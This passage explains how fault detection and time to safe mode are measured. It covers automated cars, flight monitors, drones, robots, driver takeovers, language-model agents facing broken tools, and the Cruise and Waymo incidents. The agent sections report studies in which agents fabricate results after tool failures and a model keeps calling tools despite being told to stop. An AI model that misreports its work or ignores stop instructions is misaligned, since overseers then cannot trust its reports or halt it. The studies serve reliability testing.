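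They also don't give the test speed, but the stopping time sets a rough upper limit on it. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 8 m/s every second, so a car that stops in 1.25 seconds was travelling at no more than about 10 m/s (36 km/h). From 25 m/s, the same braking would take just over 3 seconds, so the Mégane's result cannot be applied to motorway driving.

A gradual fault takes longer to detect because the supervisor reacts only when the car has left its permitted range. On a straight road, a small constant steering error produces a roughly constant sideways acceleration *a*. The time until the car has drifted by a tolerance *e* is:

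*t* = √(2*e*/*a*)

With a tolerance of 0.5 metres and a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², the car reaches the limit after 1 second. At 0.25 m/s² it takes 2 seconds, and at 0.04 m/s² it takes 5. A faster computer barely shortens these delays, because the supervisor detects nothing until the car crosses the limit. Halving the tolerance would shorten the 2-second delay to 1.4 seconds but would cause more false trips on bends and rough roads.

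The average detection time of 0.102 seconds for path faults is far shorter than such a drift, so the researchers probably started timing when the car left the permitted range, not when they injected the fault. If the car drifted for 2 seconds and then took 1.25 seconds to stop, its time to safe mode would be 3.25 seconds.

### A safety monitor on a fighter jet

Aircraft engineers use runtime monitors, which watch a controller during flight and override it when necessary, as in the simplex architecture. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested one on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified for experiments.

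Their monitor, called Guardrails, doesn't wait for a limit and then switch to a backup. It continually simulates what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre immediately. In these tests, the manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The monitor then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

*λ* = e^(−*βh*)

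Here *h* is the smallest safety margin that the monitor predicts during the backup manoeuvre, and *β* sets how early the monitor begins to intervene. If *β* is 1, the backup has 5% of the control at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1, and full control at a margin of zero.

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, the team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights. The pilot tried to exceed limits on altitude, position and g-force, the load a pilot feels in a tight turn. In one test, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll the jet into a forbidden area, and Guardrails kept it flying along the boundary. In the altitude test, the jet stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, bouncing gently near the limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup.

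The jet exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. Guardrails had capped the command at 4 g, but the aircraft's response lagged behind the command and then overshot it. An aircraft can therefore exceed a limit even when the command is within it, and a time measurement that ended when the monitor issued the command would miss the overshoot.

Singletary and colleagues report that all 14 scenarios succeeded. Even if these had been a random sample of dangerous situations, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%. A human pilot was flying, so the tests did not show how the monitor handles a neural network's mistakes. Guardrails is designed to supervise AI pilots too, but it would still need accurate information about the aircraft's position and motion.

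### NASA's drone flights

NASA tested a monitor that changes a drone's flight mode instead of blending commands. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes 61 test flights in which the monitor only recorded what it would have done, followed by 54 flights between July 2022 and October 2023 in which it could act.

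The drone had eight motors and a commercial autopilot. The monitor ran on separate computers and chose between three responses:

| Problem | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle nearby | Less than 15.24 metres (50 feet) away | Hover |
| Pilot's radio link lost | Control signal below its minimum | Fly to an assigned landing place |
| Battery low | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
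| Satellite navigation failing | Too few satellites or too uncertain a position | Land immediately |

If several problems occurred at once, landing immediately took priority over flying to the assigned place, which took priority over hovering. In one flight, the drone was close to a virtual building and above a virtual crowd. The monitor triggered an immediate landing because the crowd posed the greater risk. This shows the limits of the set-up, since landing immediately over a real crowd could injure someone.

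Most of the hazards were simulated, but one flight included a real loss of signal. The link that carries flight data to the ground station weakened briefly, and the autopilot's own failsafe started flying the drone to a landing site. The pilot took over, put the drone into a hover and waited about a minute for the signal to recover.

Ancel and colleagues describe the autopilot's response to the monitor as "nearly immediate" in almost all cases but give no distribution of response times. The timing of the monitor's checks allows a rough estimate of the delay before a response. The monitor compared the drone's position with nearby obstacles twice a second, so it could take up to 0.5 seconds to detect that the drone had come too close. At 10 m/s, the drone would cover 5 metres in that time, a third of the warning distance. The monitor treated the autopilot as failed only after more than 10 seconds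 without its regular signal, during which the drone could travel more than 100 metres at the same speed.

The tests ended when the autopilot changed mode, and the pilot usually took control soon afterwards. They therefore measured whether the drone began the right response, but not whether it reached a stable hover or landed safely.

### Flight tests with learned controllers

*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes flights between 2006 and 2008 in which NASA tested a neural-network flight controller by injecting faults into the aircraft's control surfaces, the moving parts that steer it. The results ranged from slightly better pitch response to occasional roll oscillations that the pilot's corrections made worse. NASA judged the controller by pilot ratings and flight performance rather than by time to safe mode. In 2009, it began a new project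 with more emphasis on verifying adaptive controllers.

AI agents have since flown full-size fighter jets. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 they used an infrared sensor to guide the X-62 VISTA through 27 interceptions in eight flights. According to Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a parallel programme added another company's AI agent and tested rules to stop autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by their operators. These tests combine a software agent with enforced limits on a real aircraft. The 27 interceptions show how well the agents did their job, but they don't measure how quickly the aircraft would respond to a fault.

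In July 2026, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced that an AI agent was also flying a converted F-16 under human supervision (DARPA, 2026). Those tests were still under way.

A hypothetical flight test called Have Leash would address the combination more directly. A neural network would fly an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one, while a monitor kept it at a safe distance and inside the test area. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analysed the test's hazards in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*.

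The design has three layers of protection. The monitor would adjust unsafe commands from the network. If the aircraft still left a restricted range of speeds and manoeuvres, separate safety trips would switch off the network and the monitor and restore the ordinary flight controls. A safety pilot on board could also take over at any time. The analysis covers wrong commands and commands that come too early or too late, but it includes no flight results.

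| Test | Controller | Status | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA control-surface faults | Neural network with a pilot | Completed, 2006–2008 | Mixed handling, some roll oscillations |
| NASA drone monitor | Commercial autopilot | Completed, 2022–2023 | Correct mode changes, no response-time distribution |
| Guardrails | Human pilot | Completed, 2024 | 14 scenarios, small g-force overshoots |
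| X-62 interceptions | AI agents | Completed, 2026 | 27 interceptions |
| Converted F-16 | AI agent | Under way in July 2026 | Agent controlled the aircraft in flight |
| Have Leash | Neural network | Hypothetical, 2022 | Hazard analysis only |

None of the reported results includes the time between a fault in a learned controller and entry into a safe mode. A test could measure this by injecting a wrong command from the network at a known moment, then recording when the monitor intervened and when the aircraft returned to steady flight. Testers could begin with small errors at high altitude, where the safety pilot would have time to recover.

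### Stopping times of robots and machinery

Factory engineers have a more settled way to use stopping times. They attach a sensor to the moving part, trigger a stop and record the time until the dangerous movement ends. This time depends on the machine's speed and load, so testing an empty robot arm at low speed can give a result that is far too short.

ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, requires manufacturers to publish stopping times and distances for several conditions. Its 2011 edition used 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, load and arm extension. It also distinguished between cutting the power at once and braking under power before cutting it, since the stopping time and the arm's path can differ between the two.

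ISO 13855, whose latest edition dates from 2024, turns the time into a distance. It covers the placing of safeguards such as light curtains, which stop a machine when a person interrupts their beams. In simplified form, the minimum distance between the safeguard and the danger is:

*S* = *K* × *T* + allowance

*K* is the person's approach speed, and *T* is the total time from detection of the person until the machine stops. The allowance covers how far a person can reach past the safeguard before it detects them. The 2024 edition separates this reach from any supplementary distance the installation needs.

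Suppose a safeguard takes 0.05 seconds to respond, the control system takes another 0.05, and the robot needs 0.4 seconds to stop. *T* is then 0.5 seconds. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s, with an allowance of 0.85 metres for an outstretched arm, the distance is:

1.6 × 0.5 + 0.85 = 1.65 metres

If a camera with a learned person detector replaced the safeguard and took 0.3 seconds to recognise someone, *T* would rise to 0.75 seconds and the distance to 2.05 metres, assuming the same allowance. The workspace would need an extra 40 centimetres on that side, even though the robot's brakes would be unchanged.

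The calculation assumes that the safeguard detects the person. If the camera freezes or the learned model misses someone in unusual clothing, no distance based on normal response time is enough. Engineers have to handle these failures separately, for example with a second sensor or a monitor that stops the robot when the camera feed is stale.

### When the fallback is a person

Some automated cars respond to a fault by signaling the driver to take over. The driver's response can take longer than all the electronic steps combined.

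*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for groups of drivers ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers vary more than this, because averaging removes the differences within each group.

Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, and sooner after a sound or vibration than after a visual signal alone. They took longer when holding a phone or another device. Groups with longer average times tended to have more variation between drivers, so a situation that slows the typical driver may delay the slowest ones even more.

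These differences matter when designers set a deadline. In the 2018 openpilot simulations, the average time between the first alert and a hazard was as short as 2.71 seconds in one situation. That is close to the average takeover time in the meta-analysis, so an average driver would respond just as the hazard occurred. Some rules allow ten seconds for a handover, but even that would be too short for the slowest group.

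Takeover time usually ends when the driver touches the controls or first steers or brakes, but the driver may still not know what the surrounding traffic is doing. In *"Take over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either 5 or 7 seconds to deal with an obstacle. The drivers with less time reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. A shorter takeover time can therefore indicate a rushed response.

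Drivers can take much longer to steer steadily again than to take the wheel. In the simulator study *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), they needed about 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable steering. A car whose driver takes the wheel after 3 seconds may wander in its lane for another half minute. If the safe mode is defined as "a person is driving safely", the time to safe mode should be measured until the steering is stable and the driver is responding to traffic.

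Driving simulators also make takeovers easier in some ways. Participants know they are in an experiment and may expect a takeover request, and a session rarely reproduces hours of uneventful driving. But drivers may pay more attention when the danger is real. The averages are therefore useful for comparing warnings and tasks, but a poor guide to how quickly a particular driver will respond on the road.

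### Which times can be compared

The figures in these studies start and stop at different moments:

| Measurement | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Mégane detection time | Probably when the car meets the definition of a fault | Supervisor identifies the fault |
| Mégane stopping time | Supervisor identifies the fault | Car stops |
| Machine response time | Safeguard detects a person | Dangerous movement ends |
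| Driver takeover time | Car asks the driver to take over | Driver touches the controls, steers or brakes |

The Mégane's 1.07 seconds includes braking, while the drivers' 2.72 seconds ends before the car has slowed down. The 1.65-second difference is therefore not a measure of how much faster an automatic stop is.

A fair comparison between automatic braking and a handover to the driver times both until the car has stopped. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 25 m/s stopped in 5.6 seconds, including 0.4 seconds to detect the frozen camera and 5 seconds of braking. If the car instead asked the driver to brake, and the driver braked equally hard 2.7 seconds later, the total would be 8.1 seconds. With 100 metres of clear road, the automatic system would stop the car in time, but the driver's car would still be travelling at about 72 km/h when it reached the end.

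Detection times from the Mégane are comparable because they come from the same car and supervisor. Robot stopping times are comparable when the speed, load, arm position and type of stop match. Takeover times are comparable only if the warning, the driving situation and the driver's activity before the request are similar, and the studies use the same definition of when the driver has taken over.

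## Broken tools and messages in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as writing text. The program gives the model a list of tools, such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer, and runs whichever one the model selects. An agent that stops may leave a payment half finished, whereas a car that has stopped in a safe place can usually stay there.

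### How a tool call can go wrong

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for €500. One tool call then has five steps:

1. The language model writes a request that names the payment tool, the amount and the account.
2. The program around the model sends the request to the bank.
3. The bank makes the payment and sends a reply.
4. The program adds the reply to the text that the model reads.
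5. The model reads the reply and chooses the next action.

A fault can enter at any of these steps, or between two agents that share the work:

| Fault | Example in the payment task |
|---|---|
| Timeout | No reply arrives from the bank within 10 seconds |
| Error message | The bank's server is unavailable or denies access |
| Malformed result | The reply breaks off halfway |
| Plausible but false result | A normal-looking reply gives the wrong account balance |
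| Lost message | The agent that approves payments never receives the invoice from the agent that reads them |

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify problem reports from 1,774 public MCP projects. About 70% of the failures produced explicit error messages, 13% produced plausible but wrong results, and 8% produced no reply. The true share of wrong results is probably higher, because people can't report errors they don't notice.

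### Safe mode for software that acts

An agent has at least four possible safe modes:

- Stop and make no more tool calls.
- Ask a person what to do.
- Undo the changes it has made.
- Continue read-only, so that it can look things up but can't change anything.

Stopping is the simplest response, but it is safe only if no transaction is half finished. Asking a person prevents further mistakes, but an open transaction stays open until the person answers, which may take hours. Undoing works for a draft or a reservation but not for an email that someone has read, and a bank transfer may be reversible only if the recipient agrees. The undo is a tool call, so it can fail too.

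Read-only operation is a form of graceful degradation and often the best first step, because the agent can find out what happened without making it worse. The agent can then finish or undo the open transaction, stop, and report to a person.

An agent can handle some faults without entering a safe mode. If a web search fails because of a brief network problem, the agent can retry the search, and stopping the whole task would be a false trip.

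### Why stopping and retrying can both do harm

In the payment task, suppose the agent sends the request and receives no reply within 10 seconds. It can't tell from the timeout whether the bank made the payment but the reply was lost, or the bank never received the request.

| Agent's next action | If the bank has paid | If the bank never received the request |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The supplier has the money, but the invoice still shows as unpaid | The supplier is still waiting |
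| Retry | The company pays €1,000 | The company pays €500, as intended |
| Assume success | The records are correct | The invoice shows as paid, but the supplier has nothing |

None of the three actions is right in both cases. Even stopping can lead to a double payment, because an employee who later sees the invoice listed as unpaid may pay it again.

The agent can avoid paying twice if the bank supports idempotent requests, which have the same effect however often the agent sends them. The agent attaches a unique identifier to the payment, and the bank carries out only one payment with that identifier. The agent also needs a way to check what happened to the first request.

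In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested these protections separately. Xu recorded 96 responses from two language models to 24 cases and replayed them through several versions of the software that connects a model to its tools. The tools created alerts, updated support tickets and changed the status of cases. Xu injected ten types of fault, including crashes and lost replies, in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

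A follow-up experiment covered the situation in the payment example, in which the action succeeds but the reply is lost or late. These are the Linux results for 100 trials of each version:

| Version | Repeated the action | Outcome still unknown | Eventually succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple versions with no protection against repeats | 66 | 100 | 0 |
| Identifiers and a log of actions, but no check with the target system | 0 | 100 | 0 |
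| Full version, which also checks what happened | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Identifiers prevented every duplicate, but with identifiers alone the software could not tell whether the action had happened. The simple versions had no recovery procedure, so their lack of success is partly a result of the design.

In the other 34 trials, the simple versions avoided a duplicate because the target system accepted the change only if the case was still in its earlier state. A bank could similarly reject a second payment for the same invoice.

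Xu also timed 138 recoveries on each platform. The median was 1.09 seconds on Windows and 0.28 seconds on Linux. Timing started when the recovery procedure began, so these figures cover only part of the time to safe mode. They exclude the time the system took to detect the fault and restart.

The full version handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. When Xu injected faults into its evidence storage, the full version left 75 of 100 actions unresolved instead of marking them complete without proof. The trials reuse the same 24 cases, so hundreds of successes do not bound the failure rate as tightly as hundreds of independent runs would. Xu also replayed recorded responses, so the study tests the software around the model but not the model's decisions after a fault.

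### Visible errors and false results

Other experiments leave the decision to the model. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o on booking meetings and flights, handling support tickets and placing orders. Some of the 1,280 tests included injected timeouts, rate limits, incomplete replies and outdated data.

ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and tool calls, recovered from 38 of 47 visible errors (81%) and needed 1.2 extra tool calls on average. Reflexion agents, which are more complex and also review their own failures, recovered from 35 of 52 (67%) and needed 1.8 extra calls. If the two types were equally good at recovering, a gap this large in their recovery rates would arise by chance about one time in eight. The recovery figures leave out false and incomplete data, and Gupta did not measure safe stopping or time in seconds.

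*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared visible errors with false results. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks, each with one fault-free version and four faulty versions. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and allowed at most 25 steps per task.

An agent counted as having recovered if it retried a temporary fault, found another route around a permanent one, or stopped when no other route existed. These are the average recovery rates when the instructions warned the agent that tools might fail:

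| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Visible error | 81% | 38% |
| Plausible but false result | 28% | 18% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43% of tasks with temporary false results when given the warning and 7% without it. The model could therefore detect many false results but did not look for them by default. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that a brief hint about what was wrong with the tools turned most failures into successes.

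*AgentCheck* (2026) changed the replies that tools sent to five agent set-ups and found the same difference between visible and hidden faults. The agents passed about nine in ten tests with visible tool errors, but only about half of those with bad data.

Some agents invent a result when they can't get one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) injected nine types of fault into tools that worked with real files, a database and a local web server. Agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs, and in 6% to 26% they confidently stated a result they had never obtained. An invented answer can make recovery look fast, because the agent finishes without further tool calls.

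*Bench2Robust* (2026) classifies faults by whether the agent should retry, switch tools or stop. Tool failures lowered performance in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. Giving agents a structured record of earlier tool failures improved robustness by 16.8 points on one set of shopping tasks, without retraining.

### Where the error message appears

An agent's response can also depend on how the program presents the error. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model went through 720 or 900 artificial conversations in a main experiment. The right response was to repeat the call after a temporary error, change it after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable one.

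Whether Llama-3.3-70B stopped after an unrecoverable error depended on how the program reported the error. The model stopped after 95% of these errors when the program left the error in the tool's reply. When the program deleted the failed call and added a note to the user's earlier message, the model stopped in only 2% of cases, even though the note included a warning that retrying would not help. When the program kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message, the model stopped every time.

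A smaller Llama model had the same problem. Even when given the instruction "Do not call any tool again", it did not stop in any of 60 tests. A program that needs to guarantee a stop should therefore block the tool calls itself.

Woo and colleagues also ran a coding agent with two models on six tasks that depended on a data service, and made the service deny access. With the new form of error message, the agent reported the problem after a single request in all 12 runs. With the original form, it made an average of 7.7 requests with one model and 3.8 with the other, and it wrote a made-up result file in 33% and 50% of runs. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%.

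These tests measure safe stopping directly, and the number of requests after the error roughly measures how long the agent took to stop. Woo and colleagues did not report this time in seconds.

On ToolMaze, the method raised success with visible errors by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. It gave correct guidance for only 30% of those errors and none for most of the rest. False results produce no error message for the method to move. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) instead adds a note to the tool's reply, naming the failed check and the tools available for recovery. Woo and colleagues report that this raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

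Woo and colleagues tell the model that a temporary error should disappear on a second try. Retrying could cause a double payment, so they recommend giving this advice only for tools that are safe to run again.

### Faults between agents

When several agents share a task, one agent's output becomes another's input. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delayed, dropped, shortened and altered the messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B on 100 tasks from web browsing, programming and office work.

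In the simplest arrangement, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to the agent that makes the final decision. In the "flat" arrangement, the worker also sends its evidence directly to that last agent. The flat arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% for the simplest arrangement.

Most of the advantage came from faults in the worker's evidence message. The injected fault never affected the direct copy, so the test favoured the flat arrangement. Zhou and colleagues found that a second path does not help if the same fault affects both.

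Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and zero when the evidence message never arrived. In one silent failure, the final answer was correct but three required pieces of evidence were missing. The run counted as a failure because some tasks require evidence as well as an answer.

AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes a tool that damages the replies an agent receives from its language model. Its makers tested 65 fault settings on five agent systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Seed-1.8, and measured how many correct answers each system lost. Shortened replies did the most damage because they looked like valid output, while server errors usually led to a retry.

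The faults are also hard to identify afterwards. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), language models examined records of 275 runs covering ten types of injected fault. The best model named the right type in 24.8% of cases, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Many agents could therefore fail to choose the right safe mode even if they detect a fault.

Only one of these experiments on groups of agents focuses on time. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) added a single one-second delay to ChatDev, a group of agents that write software together. They ran 30 tasks five times under each condition.

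Delaying one call to the language model lengthened the whole run by 48 seconds on average, and delaying one message between agents lengthened it by 59 seconds. The medians were much lower, at about 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very long runs account for much of the average. Agents can also take different steps each time they run, so some of the extra time may be ordinary variation. The experiment measured the time to finish the task, not the time to a safe mode.

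### Do stronger models recover better?

Zhu and colleagues found that recovery improved with model size, but more slowly than success without faults. For each tenfold increase in size, the recovery rate rose by 4.9 percentage points, while success without faults rose by 17.9 points.

Iannillo and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20B with gpt-oss-120B in three agent frameworks. They ran each pairing of model and framework on 25 tasks, three times under each of three conditions, totaling 1,350 runs. Faults reduced the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model's score fell by at least as large a proportion as the smaller model's.

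The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Iannillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared by size | Six open models from four developers | Two sizes of one model |
| Performance without faults | 42% to 76% of tasks completed | About the same for both sizes |
| Visible errors | Half of the faulty tests | 71% of the fault mix |
| Permanent faults | Half of the faulty tests | 91% of the fault mix |
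| Credit for stopping correctly | Yes | No separate credit |

The larger gpt-oss model was hardly better than the smaller one at these tasks even without faults, so comparing them shows little about whether a more capable agent recovers better. Many faults were also permanent, so some tasks may have been impossible to finish. An agent that stopped and reported the broken tool could get a low score, even though stopping and reporting may have been the safest response.

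The scoring could also reward the unsafe habit of answering from memory instead of using a tool. One agent converted units this way and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task, but only 1.2 for its use of tools.

The results are also less precise than the disagreement suggests. The trend in ToolMaze predicts a gain of about four percentage points for a model six times as large. Iannillo and colleagues could not rule out that the larger model kept a share of its score nearly 40 points higher or lower than the smaller model did. The ToolMaze models also came from different developers, so differences in training may explain part of their trend.

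Other results also suggest that system design matters more than the choice of model. Zhou and colleagues rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs by switching to the flat arrangement, but only 0.2% to 4.5% by changing the model. In Gupta's tests, GPT-4o cost 82 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash but was no more reliable.

AgentChaos goes further and states that the ranking of agent systems was the same with all four models, but its figures for a set of programming problems support this only for the worst system. That system, MapCoder, passes work through a fixed series of agents and lost 46 to 49 percentage points with every model. The other three systems in that comparison lost 15 to 24 points, and their order changed with the model.

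### Seconds, steps and irreversible actions

None of these studies measured the full time from a fault to a safe mode:

| Study | Size of test | Task success | Safe stopping | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | 1,280 runs | Yes | No | Extra tool calls |
| AgentChaos | 65 fault settings, five systems | Yes | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2,000 test cases | Yes | Yes, combined with other recoveries | Wasted tool calls |
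| Iannillo and colleagues | 1,350 runs | Yes | No | Total run time |
| Xu | 7,513 trials on each platform | Yes, for single actions | Partly, as unresolved actions | Seconds from the start of recovery |
| Woo and colleagues | 720 or 900 conversations per model | Yes | Yes | Extra tool calls |
| Zhou and colleagues | Over 29,000 runs | Yes | No | No |
| Seyedghorban and colleagues | 150 runs per condition | No | No | Total run time |

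A tester could measure it by first defining safe mode in terms of records outside the agent. In the payment task, the bank's records and the company's invoices must agree, and the agent must make no further changes. The clock starts when the bank's reply goes missing. These invented results show how three agents might respond after the bank has made the payment:

| | Agent A checks with the bank | Agent B pays again | Agent C stops |
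|---|---|---|---|
| Last action | 21 s | 17 s | 10 s |
| Tool calls after the fault | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Irreversible actions after the fault | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Records agree | Yes | No | No |
| Time to safe mode | 21 s | Not reached | Not reached |

Agent A finds the payment at the bank and marks the invoice as paid. It takes the longest, but only it reaches safe mode on its own. Agent B might report success, because its second payment succeeded and it marked the invoice as paid. Agent C leaves the invoice unpaid in the company's records. If a person corrects the record two hours later, the time to safe mode is two hours.

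Measuring time in seconds is useful when something outside the agent has a deadline, such as a supplier who will cancel an order at noon. But the measured time also depends on the speed of the model and how busy its servers are, so a faster computer can improve the result even if the agent makes the same decisions.

Steps, counted as tool calls after the fault, are easier to compare between computers. Zhu and colleagues use them to calculate a recovery cost:

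cost = 1 − (fewest calls needed ÷ calls used)

If an agent needs at least four more calls to finish the task but uses eight, its cost is 0.5. A failed run has a cost of 1, whether the agent gave up after two calls or continued for 20. A separate count of calls before a safe stop would show that difference. Counting steps can also miss long waits, since a single call may hang for several minutes.

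Irreversible actions are the closest measure of harm. A slow response is dangerous in a car because the car keeps moving, but an agent that waits ten minutes may do no damage. One that sends 50 wrong payments in ten seconds may do a great deal. Before the test, the tester should list the irreversible actions, such as payments, emails and permanent deletions. The tester should record their size as well as their number, because one wrong payment of €50,000 is worse than ten of €5.

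For false results, the clock should start when the agent receives the false data. Many agents will never detect it, so some runs will be censored, meaning they end before the agent reaches safe mode. The tester should still count a double payment as harm.

Deadlines can be set in the same three units. *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends running fault-injection tests at least once a month and documenting a limit on recovery time for each scenario. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) limits steps, tool calls and retries across 6,800 tasks. A company could also limit irreversible actions after a fault.

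For payments, that limit may have to be zero. As with the BMW safety goals that allow no time, fast detection can't meet such a limit, because the agent may send a second payment before anything detects the fault. The program around the model has to hold each new payment until it has confirmed what happened to the last one.

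## Failures of deployed AI systems

A failure in service can act as an unplanned fault injection. It involves real traffic, bystanders and company staff, but parts of the timeline are usually missing because nobody chose when the fault would occur or synchronised the recorders.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath.

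Most of the evidence comes from a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed both with California's utilities regulator. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged their timelines:

| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
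| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, the last moment at which braking could have prevented contact |
| −0.41 s | The taxi's software predicts a collision |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It begins to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the taxi's video and sound |
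| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a degraded mode |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good |

The software chose its response based on where it estimated the impact had occurred. Exponent concluded that misclassifying the collision as a side impact triggered a move to the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the position as a place to stop.

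If time to safe mode were measured from the impact to the taxi's first standstill, it would be 1.78 seconds, but the taxi stayed still for only a twentieth of a second. Requiring it to stay still for two seconds would change the result to 8.8 seconds. The pedestrian was still under the taxi then, with a tyre on at least one leg. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the impact. The reports don't establish when they freed her, so it is unknown when the situation became safe for her.

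The taxi never detected that it was dragging someone, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. A check meant for wheel problems stopped the taxi because her body was resisting its motion and one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The Quinn Emanuel report estimates that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Even that response was slow. The stop took 3 seconds, while hard braking from 7.7 mph takes less than half a second. Exponent writes that the degraded mode caused an "immediate stop", but Koopman points out that Cruise's definition of the mode describes gradual slowing.

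Exponent found no hardware or software failure behind the collision. Tests that only broke components might never have produced this case, because the software could misjudge the scene while every component worked as built. The assumption that moving out of traffic reduces risk was also wrong here. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be under the car.

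Cruise's remote staff saw and heard the impact, but its wider response team did not receive a clear message that the taxi had moved with the pedestrian underneath until 3:45 a.m., more than six hours later. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The service never resumed carrying passengers without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

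On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them.

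Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities regulator a timeline. The city's emergency services added theirs in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026):

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic lights are dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo taxi blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some taxis because its own facilities have lost power |
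| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo taxi, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service in most areas |

Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes after the surge in requests and almost six hours after the first lights went dark. It has not disclosed when its staff recognised the problem. The company has since added an automatic alert for surges in requests about dark traffic lights, which suggests it had none at the time.

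No published record gives the time to safe mode for the whole fleet either. A reasonable definition of safe mode would require every taxi in the area to be parked out of traffic or back at a depot. The peak in reports after 5:55 p.m. indicates that suspending new rides did not clear the streets. Normal service had returned by Sunday evening, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

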